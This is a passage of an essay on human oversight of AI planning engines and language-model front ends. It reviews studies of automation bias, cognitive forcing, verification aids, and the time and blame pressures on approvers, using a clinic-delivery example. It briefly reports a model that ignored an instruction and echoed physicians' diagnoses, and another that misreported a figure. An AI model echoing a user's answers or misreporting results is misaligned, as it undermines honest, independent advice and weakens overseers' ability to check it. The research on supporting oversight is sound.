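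Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods that help people rely on AI appropriately. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the prediction, but people with interactive explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the prediction was wrong.

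*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in deciding before seeing a language model's analysis. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through written patient cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The others entered their answers using only ordinary reference sources, then saw the model's analysis. The model could also produce a table that compared the physician's and the model's diagnoses and criticised each one.

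Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who decided first scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% after, which was not significantly lower than 85%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher, a significant difference. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was significant only when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

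The model alone scored about 90%, so physicians generally gained by following it. Because Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in its advice, the trial can't show which order helps people catch a wrong recommendation. When physicians decided first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12.

The trial also suggests that a language model's second opinion may not be independent if the model has been given the physician's answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, quotes an instruction telling the model to analyse each case before considering those answers, but the model seems not to have followed it. In a sample of cases where it had received the physician's three diagnoses, its list included all three 48% of the time. In matched cases where it had not received them, its list included all three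 of another physician's diagnoses only 3% of the time.

A physician could easily take that agreement as confirmation. A planning engine avoids the problem if it computes the plan without using the dispatcher's first choice as input, but the language model that writes the summary could still slant it towards that choice. The language model should therefore write the summary before it receives the dispatcher's choice.

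### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed "evaluative AI", in which the software may narrow the options, but the user decides which ones to examine and asks for evidence for and against each. If the dispatcher proposed serving A and D, the front end would reply that this plan serves the most urgent clinic and leaves an hour unused, but makes B and C wait.

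*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports one of the more favourable tests, in which 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, another saw the explanation without the prediction, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price bands. The system's predictions were wrong for half the houses.

| | Prediction and explanation | Explanation alone | Evidence on every option |
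|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence on every option were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But evidence can mislead as badly as a recommendation. One house was in the high price band, but all the evidence for the medium band was favourable, and every participant chose medium.

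*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those with the evaluative design could click buttons to see evidence for and against. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, though the evaluative group had the lowest average. That group took 52 seconds per judgement, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation.

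Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides every time, whereas the house-price design showed some of it automatically. The quality of the advice may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool, so hiding its recommendations mostly hid good advice. The house-price system was wrong half the time, so hiding its recommendations was much more useful.

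Gaole He and colleagues tested a conversational version of Miller's idea, using a scripted chatbot that steered people back to the facts behind their first answers. The steering did not significantly increase trust or appropriate reliance compared with the same chatbot without it. However, the study tested only part of Miller's idea, because the chatbot still showed its prediction.

### A lower standard of evidence

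These designs may also change how much evidence people require before approving a plan, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose two dispatchers each review 100 good plans and 100 bad ones. If one approves 90 of the good plans and 30 of the bad, and the other approves 70 and 10, both make 160 correct decisions, even though the second requires more evidence.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good from bad from the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. If *H* is the share of good plans approved and *F* the share of bad plans approved, then

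sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where Z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Both dispatchers have a sensitivity of about 1.8. The first has a criterion of −0.38 and the second +0.38, which means that the second requires more evidence before approving a plan.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants were given a recommended answer by an AI system that was right 70% of the time, while others could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

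Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who received a recommendation required less evidence to say yes than people working without AI, even when they could also explore alternative interpretations. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

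The criterion was about 1.16 without AI and fell by only 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the kind of recommendation, so people still required a good deal of evidence. Knowing more about this type of puzzle made people better at it but did not prevent the shift. If the same happens with plans, an organisation that tracks only the share of correct approvals could fail to notice that its approvers' standards are gradually falling.

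### Several plans, or a case against one

An approver who sees only one plan can accept it or look for faults, but one who sees several has to compare them. Some evidence from outside planning supports this. Kornowicz cites research by Cresswell and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when software showed them the most likely labels. Comparison can still fail if people look for faults in only one option, as happened with the pilots who tried several routes to San Antonio.

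The plans also need to differ in ways that matter. If a front end asks for the engine's three best construction schedules, it may get three copies that differ by a day in one minor activity. For the clinics, it could require the next plan to change the decision on at least two of them:

(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*) + *d* ≥ 2.

Each term equals 1 if the new plan serves that clinic and the plan for A, B and C does not, or the reverse. The best plan that meets this condition serves A and D. Requiring at least two changes from both of these plans gives a third, which serves B and D and scores 10. A dispatcher who knows that A received half its order yesterday might find this third plan the most useful, although the engine has no basis for ranking it first.

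The front end should show each plan's score, its unused time and the clinics it leaves waiting. It should probably not label any plan "recommended", because Benk and Miller's participants lowered their standards even when they could explore alternatives.

An assistant could instead argue against the engine's plan. The physicians' trial used a similar method, a comparison table with criticisms of both the physician's diagnoses and the model's own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the methods with a positive effect. But a language model told to object will nearly always find an objection, even to an excellent plan. In the convoy experiments, people who saw extra hazards on the recommended detour rejected nearly a third of the good recommendations.

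A planning engine can help by testing each objection before the dispatcher sees it. An untested objection such as "The truck might be late" applies to every plan. Testing can reveal a specific weakness, such as "If the truck loses 30 minutes, it will miss one of these three clinics, but A and D would still fit." The dispatcher can then judge how likely that delay is.

### Questions about a plan's assumptions

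Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about plans written by a language model. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

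Participants rated how ready the work was, and most then had to answer questions before giving a final rating and written feedback. One group picked a step and identified an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that either kind of question is better than none.

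The accuracy results are even harder to interpret. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. Given this reversal, Ghosh and colleagues' recommendation to use questions about assumptions is premature.

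Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions could help. The questions prompted people to return to the source material, and one participant realised that the plan assumed access to information that wasn't there. Some found the what-if question tiring, and one said it interrupted their thinking. In the main experiment, however, overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

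For the clinics, a question about assumptions could be "Which of these job times are you least sure of?" This question is easier to answer than an open request to find something wrong, and it draws on knowledge the engine doesn't have.

Participants in that experiment saw the plan only after the model had written the draft. Letting people change a plan before an agent carries it out gives them more control, but they can also make the plan worse, as some did when they helped an agent book flights and make payments. The effect may depend on what they can edit. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which breaking a task into editable subgoals and assumptions made it easier for people to check and steer the results. A dispatcher may be better at correcting the time for clinic D than at rearranging the whole route.

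### Two questions before the plan appears

These findings suggest a short procedure for the clinics. Before showing any plan, the front end asks the dispatcher which clinic must not be missed and the minimum slack the truck needs. Suppose the dispatcher answers "D" and "30 minutes".

The front end stores these answers without passing them to the engine, which computes its plan as usual. Ordinary code then compares the two and reports each mismatch: "You said D must not be missed, but this plan leaves it out. You asked for 30 minutes of slack, but this plan has none." Only then does the engine solve the problem again with both conditions added:

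*d* = 1 and 3*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + 4*d* ≤ 7.5.

The result is A and D, with an hour to spare. The front end can show that the dispatcher's conditions lower the priority score by one point and make B and C wait instead of D. If the dispatcher had asked for 90 minutes of slack, the result would have been C and D, with a score of 9. Seeing the lower score, the dispatcher might decide that an hour is enough.

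Adding the conditions from the start would hide this choice, because the engine would return A and D and the dispatcher would never learn that the truck could have served three clinics. Keeping the answers separate also lets a mismatch reveal a mistake on either side. The engine's priorities may be out of date, or the dispatcher may have named D out of habit when it could easily wait until tomorrow.

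The procedure requires much less from users than a complete plan. Some of the pilots who sketched their own routes needed six attempts, and nobody could work out a schedule with thousands of variables by hand. Most dispatchers could answer the two questions in a few seconds.

The procedure would miss any problem that the answers don't cover. If the dispatcher named A and accepted no slack, the plan would pass without a warning even if the road to B were closed. A third question, about anything that has changed since the morning, might reveal the closure, but each extra question makes the procedure more tedious.

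### When the friction is worth it

People tend to dislike these designs. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The convoy participants also gave worse ratings to the version that helped them most.

Friction may also lose its effect over time. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing designs sometimes make automation bias worse, and links this to alert fatigue among physicians. Ghosh and colleagues saw no sign of people clicking through, since participants answered more questions about assumptions than they had to, on average. But participants had only five tasks. A dispatcher who answers the same two questions forty times a morning may soon type "D, 30 minutes" without thinking. A manager could at least spot this in the log, but not with a checkbox that says "I have reviewed this plan".

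Some people may benefit more than others. Buçinca and colleagues grouped participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. The forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong advice from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not significant. This is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it may seem, because agreement fell in both groups and the low scorers had followed less of the wrong advice to begin with. The psychiatric study that *AI Watchdog* cites also found that forcing was particularly ineffective for low scorers.

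The most serious objection is that friction can make people reject good advice. In the house-price experiment, showing evidence on every option instead of a prediction lowered agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about 7. If the same changes applied to an engine that produces one bad plan in 50, approvers would stop an extra 0.4 bad plans and reject an extra 6.5 good ones in every 100 plans, or about 16 good plans for each bad one. This could be worthwhile if a bad plan might leave patients without medicine and rejecting a good one causes only a few minutes' delay, but not for most parcel deliveries.

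It is sensible to add friction only where its benefits are likely to outweigh the burden on users. *Who Does What?* describes proposals for such "selective frictions" in the use of language models. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people saw a recommendation in cases where the AI was more likely to be right and only an explanation in the others. They relied less on wrong advice.

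A planning engine can supply some of the triggers for questioning the user. The front end could ask its questions only when a plan has no slack, leaves out the highest-priority clinic, or is barely better than a very different alternative, or when the engine ran out of time before proving the plan optimal. The plan that serves A, B and C would meet at least the first three conditions. If five of a morning's forty plans met any of them, pausing for 30 seconds on each of the five would take two and a half minutes, compared with twenty minutes for all forty.

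But none of these triggers would respond to a problem missing from the formal model, such as the closed road. The front end should therefore also ask its questions about a few random plans, and let the dispatcher request those questions whenever something has changed on the road.

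## Designs that make a plan easy to check

A dispatcher who has to stop and answer a question about a plan still needs a way to tell whether the plan is good. If that takes ten minutes, many will guess. Suppose one plan in 50 is bad and a careful check always reveals it. Finding one bad plan then takes more than eight hours on average at ten minutes per plan, but only 12.5 minutes at 15 seconds per plan. Some designers therefore keep the approval steps as they are and change the evidence shown to the user.

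### Checking has to cost less than redoing the work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking a tool's answer against the benefit of being right, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worth it.

In five experiments, a total of 731 participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit, and the path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

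Drawing a path through the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze unaided was slow but following a line was still fairly easy. It did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Most importantly for a language front end, people who read the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation, even though the words contained the same information as the line. This was probably because readers had to trace every step on the maze themselves. A paragraph describing a schedule may likewise be harder to check than a simple chart of it.

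In an exploratory test with 15 people, a suggested path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. The software had to detect the error first, though, and a planning tool that detected a broken constraint could reject the plan instead of highlighting the error. Highlighting is more useful for things a program can detect but a person has to judge, such as a plan with no slack.

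*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws on published experiments to argue, similarly, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Of the 29 comparisons it lists, five had explanations that allowed this, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three others, but did so even without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

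They also point out that some claims are much harder to verify than others. A path drawn through a maze shows that people can reach an exit, but not that this exit is the nearest of three. They conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit to check that. A dispatcher can add up three, three and two hours to confirm that A, B and C fit into the shift, but would have to compare the plan with eleven other selections to confirm that it is the best. Showing the runner-up lets the dispatcher judge whether one priority point is worth an hour of slack, but the dispatcher still has to rely on the engine to establish that no better plan exists.

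Better writing alone is unlikely to make an answer easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models' justifications helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers were mostly other language models, whose judgements the researchers had compared with those of 19 students. Justifications from more accurate models tended to help less, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to spot. Rewording the justifications or adding a statement of confidence did not help.

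It did help to add outside information, such as the result of a fact-check or a conflict with the model's other attempts at the same problem. A planning engine can supply such information because a program can rerun the engine and compare the results.

### Reading the constraints back

Catching a mistranslated request takes the least work before the engine runs. At that point, the front end can show each line of the formal model in plain words and mark it as a hard or soft constraint.

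| Constraint in plain words | Type | What it means for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The truck works at most 8 hours | Hard | No plan can take longer |
| Serve D today, worth 6 points | Soft | The plan may leave D out if other clinics are worth more |

The last column is probably the most useful. A dispatcher who meant that D must get its delivery today might skim past the word "soft", but should notice that the plan may leave that delivery out.

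The front end should produce this text from the formal model alone. A language model that also sees the original request could repeat the dispatcher's own words, which would look right even if the formula were wrong. Ordinary code that fills in fixed sentence templates avoids this problem, though the result may sound stiff.

People may still approve constraints they should reject. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, whether sets of constraints written in a temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, the participants judged 45% of the sets correctly. They tended to say yes, so they were more accurate on valid sets than on invalid ones.

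Part of the difficulty is the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that people made errors translating between temporal logic and English in both directions. Plain words should help, but people would still have to work out what several rules do in combination.

The front end can make a plan easier to check by asking about a specific case instead of asking, "Is this correct?" For example, it could ask, "If the shift were only three hours, should the truck go to A, or should there be no plan?" The answer would show whether serving D is a hard constraint or just the highest-ranked preference, which today's plan can't reveal.

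### Checking the plan with a program

After the engine returns a plan, a separate program can check it against the constraints the user confirmed. For the clinics, the program would verify that the jobs take no more than eight hours and that the priorities add up to 12. If the dispatcher then replaced C with D by hand, the program would report that the new plan exceeds the limit by two hours.

A language model is a poor choice for this check because models readily accepted false assurances about computer code. A short conventional program is better because it gives the same answer every time and an engineer can inspect its rules.

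Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, combined constraint read-back with a checking program in a tool for everyday planning. GPT-4 writes the plans itself, without a planning engine, and the tool adds three features:

- The rule translator extracts rules from the user's request, turns them into temporal logic and shows them in plain words, with a checkbox for each.
- The flexibility sliders let the user choose how strict each rule is, up to 100% for a hard constraint.
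- The model checker, a conventional program, examines each state of the plan and lists the rules it breaks. GPT-4 then tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

Twelve people tested the tool. Each worked on two of three tasks: escorting members of a quarrelling family through a hospital, cooking for a dinner party and scheduling a busy week. They tried the full tool, a version without the sliders, a version without the rule translator, and GPT-4 with none of the three features. After each version, they rated its performance, usefulness and ease of use, and their satisfaction with it.

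The full tool scored significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for perceived performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Removing the rule translator alone significantly lowered the same three ratings, while removing the sliders alone significantly lowered only the usefulness rating. Without the rule translator, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it.

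Participants valued being able to see and correct the rules, but these results don't show that they caught more bad plans, because Lee and colleagues did not measure how often participants accepted a wrong one. Some participants called the model checker a "safety net", but feeling safe could lead people to check less. In the earlier experiments on meals and convoys, the designs that best helped people resist wrong advice got some of the worst ratings.

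VeriPlan's checks also have gaps. GPT-4 translates both the rules and the plan into the model checker's language, so a translation error could let a bad plan pass. A planning engine's output is already in a formal notation, so the plan can be checked without that step. VeriPlan also tests only a sample of the soft rules, and is less likely to test the softer ones, so it may not report a preference that the plan ignores. A list of every preference the plan fails to meet would be more useful to an approver.

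The sliders also confused four participants, who did not understand how a given percentage would affect the plan. One of them set the slider to 70% for the rule against family members walking unescorted, although the task described that rule as a hospital safety protocol. Planning software would probably be clearer if it labeled each rule "must" or "prefer" and stated a number of points for each preference. It should also prevent users from relaxing rules they have no authority to change.

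### Copying the figures

The front end then has to report the result without changing the numbers. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models write placeholders for fields in the source data, and a separate program filled in the values. For the clinics, the language model would write "[hours used] of [shift length] hours used", and the program would insert 8.0 in both places.

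Researchers asked 60 people to check summaries of basketball games, some of which contained a wrong number. When participants could hover over a number to see its source, they decided 20% faster on average and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at finding errors.

Copying prevents mistyped values, but the language model can still choose the wrong field. If it used the field for unused hours, the summary would show "0.0 of 8.0 hours used", even though the program had copied both numbers correctly. The words around the numbers can also be wrong. Horn and Gnad propose a similar safeguard for PlanCopilot, whose language model once misreported a figure. They would require the model to quote fields from the planning tool literally.

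*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes checking numbers when an answer is displayed. The language model tags each number with the data it came from, and the program that displays the answer compares the number with that data. If they match, the program marks the number as verified. Numbers without a tag get no mark, and the language model can't add the mark by writing "verified" in its answer.

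The designer has to decide how closely the numbers must match, because a loose rule could hide important information. If the program allowed rounding to whole hours, a plan that took 7.6 hours could appear as "8 of 8 hours used" and be marked as verified, and the dispatcher would not know about the 24 minutes of slack.

### What the summary has to show

Accurate figures are not enough if the language model can leave out the ones that matter. The software should therefore require certain fields in every summary: the slack, any goals the plan drops, the runner-up and the main assumptions outside the formal model. The original clinic summary was "This plan serves three of four clinics at the highest total priority." Under these rules, it would become:

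> This plan serves A, B and C, with a priority of 12, and uses all 8.0 available hours. It does not serve D. It assumes that roads are open and that no job at A, B or C overruns. The next best plan serves A and D, with a priority of 11, and takes 7.0 hours.

The dispatcher can now see that the plan has no slack, that the most urgent clinic has to wait, and that giving up one priority point would free an hour. If they have heard that the road to B is closed, the last sentence gives them a reason to connect that news with the plan.

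Someone still has to choose which assumptions to show, because even a small plan depends on dozens. The engine can help by changing each estimate slightly and solving the problem again. Adding half an hour to the job at A, B or C makes A and D the best plan, while adding half an hour at D changes nothing. The summary can therefore mention overruns at A, B and C and leave out D. The engine cannot identify conditions that are missing from the formal model, such as road closures, so people who know the work need to supply a short list of them.

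The software should also recheck the most important claims before it displays them. Horn and Gnad suggest running a query again and comparing the answers, though they have not yet tested this. For the clinics, the software could rule out the selection A, B and C, solve the problem again and confirm that the next-best plan is A and D with a priority of 11.

Repeating a query can catch a misreported answer, but not a badly chosen query. If the front end had looked only for plans that serve D and score 12, a second run would still find none. To check the claim that the truck can't serve D, it would be better to search for any plan that serves D, whatever its score. The engine would find several, and the software could correct the claim before the dispatcher read it.

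### Checks that pass on a bad plan

If the road to B is closed, the plan to serve A, B and C could still pass every automatic check. The plain-language constraints would match the formal model, the plan would satisfy them, the figures would match the engine's output, and a second run would give the same result. The dispatcher could notice the problem only from the stated assumption that the roads are open.

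The checks also can't detect a mismatch between the formal model and what the user wanted. If the dispatcher needed D served today but carelessly confirmed this as a preference, the program would accept the plan that leaves D out.

A "verified" badge could make a bad plan more convincing. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem with 162 people. Participants judged the correctness of answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles, about 70% of which were right. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from what the instructions called "a different AI" that would check the answer.

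| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation from a second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the second AI's explanation were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. Based on the averages, they accepted about 60% of wrong answers, compared with roughly 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with the three paragraphs. However, people with the paragraphs rejected more right answers, about 16% compared with 2% for people with the explanation.

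The second AI's prompt asked it to justify each answer, so it was not a fair checker, although it sometimes pointed out wrong answers. A program that tests a plan against its constraints should be far more reliable. Irons and colleagues also tested explanations rather than badges. Even so, the result suggests that people may relax when they think something else has already done the checking.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) examines a university course where students used AI-generated study materials that an expert had checked. The students' accounts suggest that they relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials systematically themselves. This was reasonable while a tutor they knew checked the materials carefully, but the label could stay in place after the checks had become cursory, for example because there was too much new material. The study recommends recording who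 checked what, and when.

Solatorio also warns that people may take a mark on a number as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct. A planning tool could reduce that risk by replacing the mark with a specific statement, such as "Checked at 09:10: fits the 8-hour shift. Not checked: roads and job times."

A precise statement helps only if someone reads it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 participants said after a short session with an AI assistant for literature reviews that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. *VizCopilot* (2025), which tested a workplace chatbot, found that people were less likely to check answers to requests that felt simple, and that they often misjudged which requests were simple.

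People look at evidence when it is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. By contrast, most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source link. Easier access may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

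The required fields therefore need to be short and visible without a click. The new clinic summary has 36 words, so a dispatcher could read forty like it, 1,440 words in total, in several minutes. Forty full lists of constraints and assumptions would probably go unread. The software should keep those lists behind a link and bring an item into the summary only if a small change to it would alter the plan or someone who knows the work has marked it essential.

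## Time, authority and law where plans are approved

A dispatcher can read forty short summaries in several minutes, but finding out whether the road to a clinic is open takes a phone call. The employer decides how many of those calls the dispatcher has time to make, whether the dispatcher may refuse a plan, and whom to blame if the refusal was a mistake. Dispatchers using the same planning tool can therefore review plans carefully in one office and approve them without checking in another.

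### Minutes per plan

Suppose an approver receives 60 plans in a four-hour shift, which leaves 4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 6 minutes, even a very conscientious approver can check at most 40 plans, and the other 20 go through unseen. Glancing at each of the remaining plans for one minute lowers the number of full checks to 36, because 36 × 6 + 24 × 1 = 240 minutes.

A front end that cut the check to 4 minutes would let the approver cover all 60 plans. But the employer might respond by sending 90. The approver could then check only 60 of them, the same two-thirds as before, and the number of unchecked plans would rise from 20 to 30. Faster checking improves oversight only if the employer doesn't fill all the saved time with more plans.

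Experiments on time pressure gave mixed results, but some workplaces allow almost no time to decide. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator could read a recommendation in that time but could hardly look for evidence against it.

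### A second source of information

Extra time also helps little if all the information available to the approver contains the same mistakes as the plan. The dispatcher with a radio can hear about the closed road from a driver. If the employer moves the job to a remote office and routes the drivers' messages through the front end, the dispatcher may see only the messages that the language model selects as relevant.

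Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe server planning at Microsoft, a fairly favourable civilian case because the planners know the commercial context that the engine lacks. But the reported benefit is speed, which doesn't show whether the planners now reject more bad plans. The engineers they no longer need to call were also a second source of information.

### Authority and blame

An approver who can override software may not know that it needs overriding. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses the Boeing 737 Max, whose new stabilising software contributed to two crashes and a near-crash. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not explained the change well, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A dispatcher would be in a similar position if a vendor, without telling anyone, updated the front end so that it turned preferences into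 hard constraints.

Blame also affects how sure people need to be before they object. Let *p* be the approver's estimate of the chance that a plan is bad, *A* the blame for approving a bad plan and *R* the blame for rejecting a good one. An approver who cared only about avoiding blame would reject the plan when

*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means *p* > *R*/(*A* + *R*).

If a bad plan does nine times as much damage as a needless rejection, the employer should want approvers to reject any plan with more than a 10% chance of being bad. If the employer blames approvers equally for both mistakes, they will reject a plan only when they think it is more than 50% likely to be bad. If they can excuse a bad plan by saying that the software recommended it, and so are blamed only a quarter as much for it as for a needless rejection, that threshold rises to 80%. Approvers don't calculate these thresholds,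 but they quickly learn which mistakes get them into trouble.

In the UK Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, errors in an accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Those who relied on the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the figures were wrong. The system did not use AI and had nothing to do with planning, but the case shows how far an organisation can go in trusting software over people.

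Accountability can also make people more careful. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. In the same researchers' 1999 study, by contrast, 39 of 40 participants made commission errors even though they could have verified the aid's advice.

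This suggests asking approvers for reasons both when they accept a plan and when they refuse one. Many offices ask only for reasons to refuse, which may discourage objections. In the emissions-checking experiment, participants who had to supply a corrected figure rejected fewer figures.

### Moral distance

Cummings argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which makes people feel less responsible for harm because a screen or an automated recommendation stands between them and the result. The idea draws partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Seventy percent of participants refused when they could see that person, compared with 35 percent when the person was remote.

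Milgram's participants were obeying a human, and Cummings did not test whether a planning interface has the same effect. The argument is still plausible for interfaces that represent people as numbers. "Objective 12" does not mention the patients at clinic D. "D's patients wait until tomorrow" is equally accurate and makes the consequence harder to miss. A designer would have to describe the patients at B and C in the same way, or the wording would bias the dispatcher towards D.

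Sharing a decision can also weaken responsibility, so Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible. This conflicts with the common practice of adding another signature when a plan is risky. Two approvers may each assume that the other has called the driver, so a second approver is probably most useful when the employer gives them a separate fact to check.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army and Navy use very similar automation in different ways. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS missile defence systems both track aircraft and missiles and guide defensive missiles towards them. Crews can identify each detected object themselves, let the system identify threats for a person to engage, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services have managed these options.

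| | Army: Patriot | Navy: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a contact, even when the system could do it alone |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement | A 1991 manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty |
| Lethal error | In 2003, Patriot units misclassified two coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988, USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people |

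In some of the Patriot incidents, a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft before the system fired. Operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system from its earlier success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's guidance and their drills, so the confirmation added little protection. The Army had a reason for its approach, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

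The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite kind of error. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a failure to interpret or trust accurate output under extreme stress. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Both accounts can be true, because the system's information was correct but hard to use.

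The comparison shows that human confirmation can mean very different things with nearly the same equipment. It doesn't show which service has the safer approach, because it involves only a handful of accidents, the two services have different missions, and the deadlier error happened in the service that put more weight on human decisions. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from it.

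A later accident, whatever part automation played in it, shows that authority also has to be used quickly. In December 2024, the crew of USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the battle watch captain, who had the authority to stop the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of it.

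### Keeping the skill to object

Approvers who never make a plan may gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad one. Pilots who rely on automation may lose skills in a similar way. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane, which its automation normally prevented, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues say that many confusing alerts were part of the cause, and describe a concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice in difficult flying. They also point out that automation has made air travel much safer overall, so removing it would be a poor remedy.

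An employer could instead have approvers occasionally make a plan by hand to maintain their skill. If one such plan takes 30 minutes, it uses the time of five full checks in the 60-plan shift, so the employer has to reduce the workload. Otherwise the approver will let more plans through unchecked.

### Military planning in 2026

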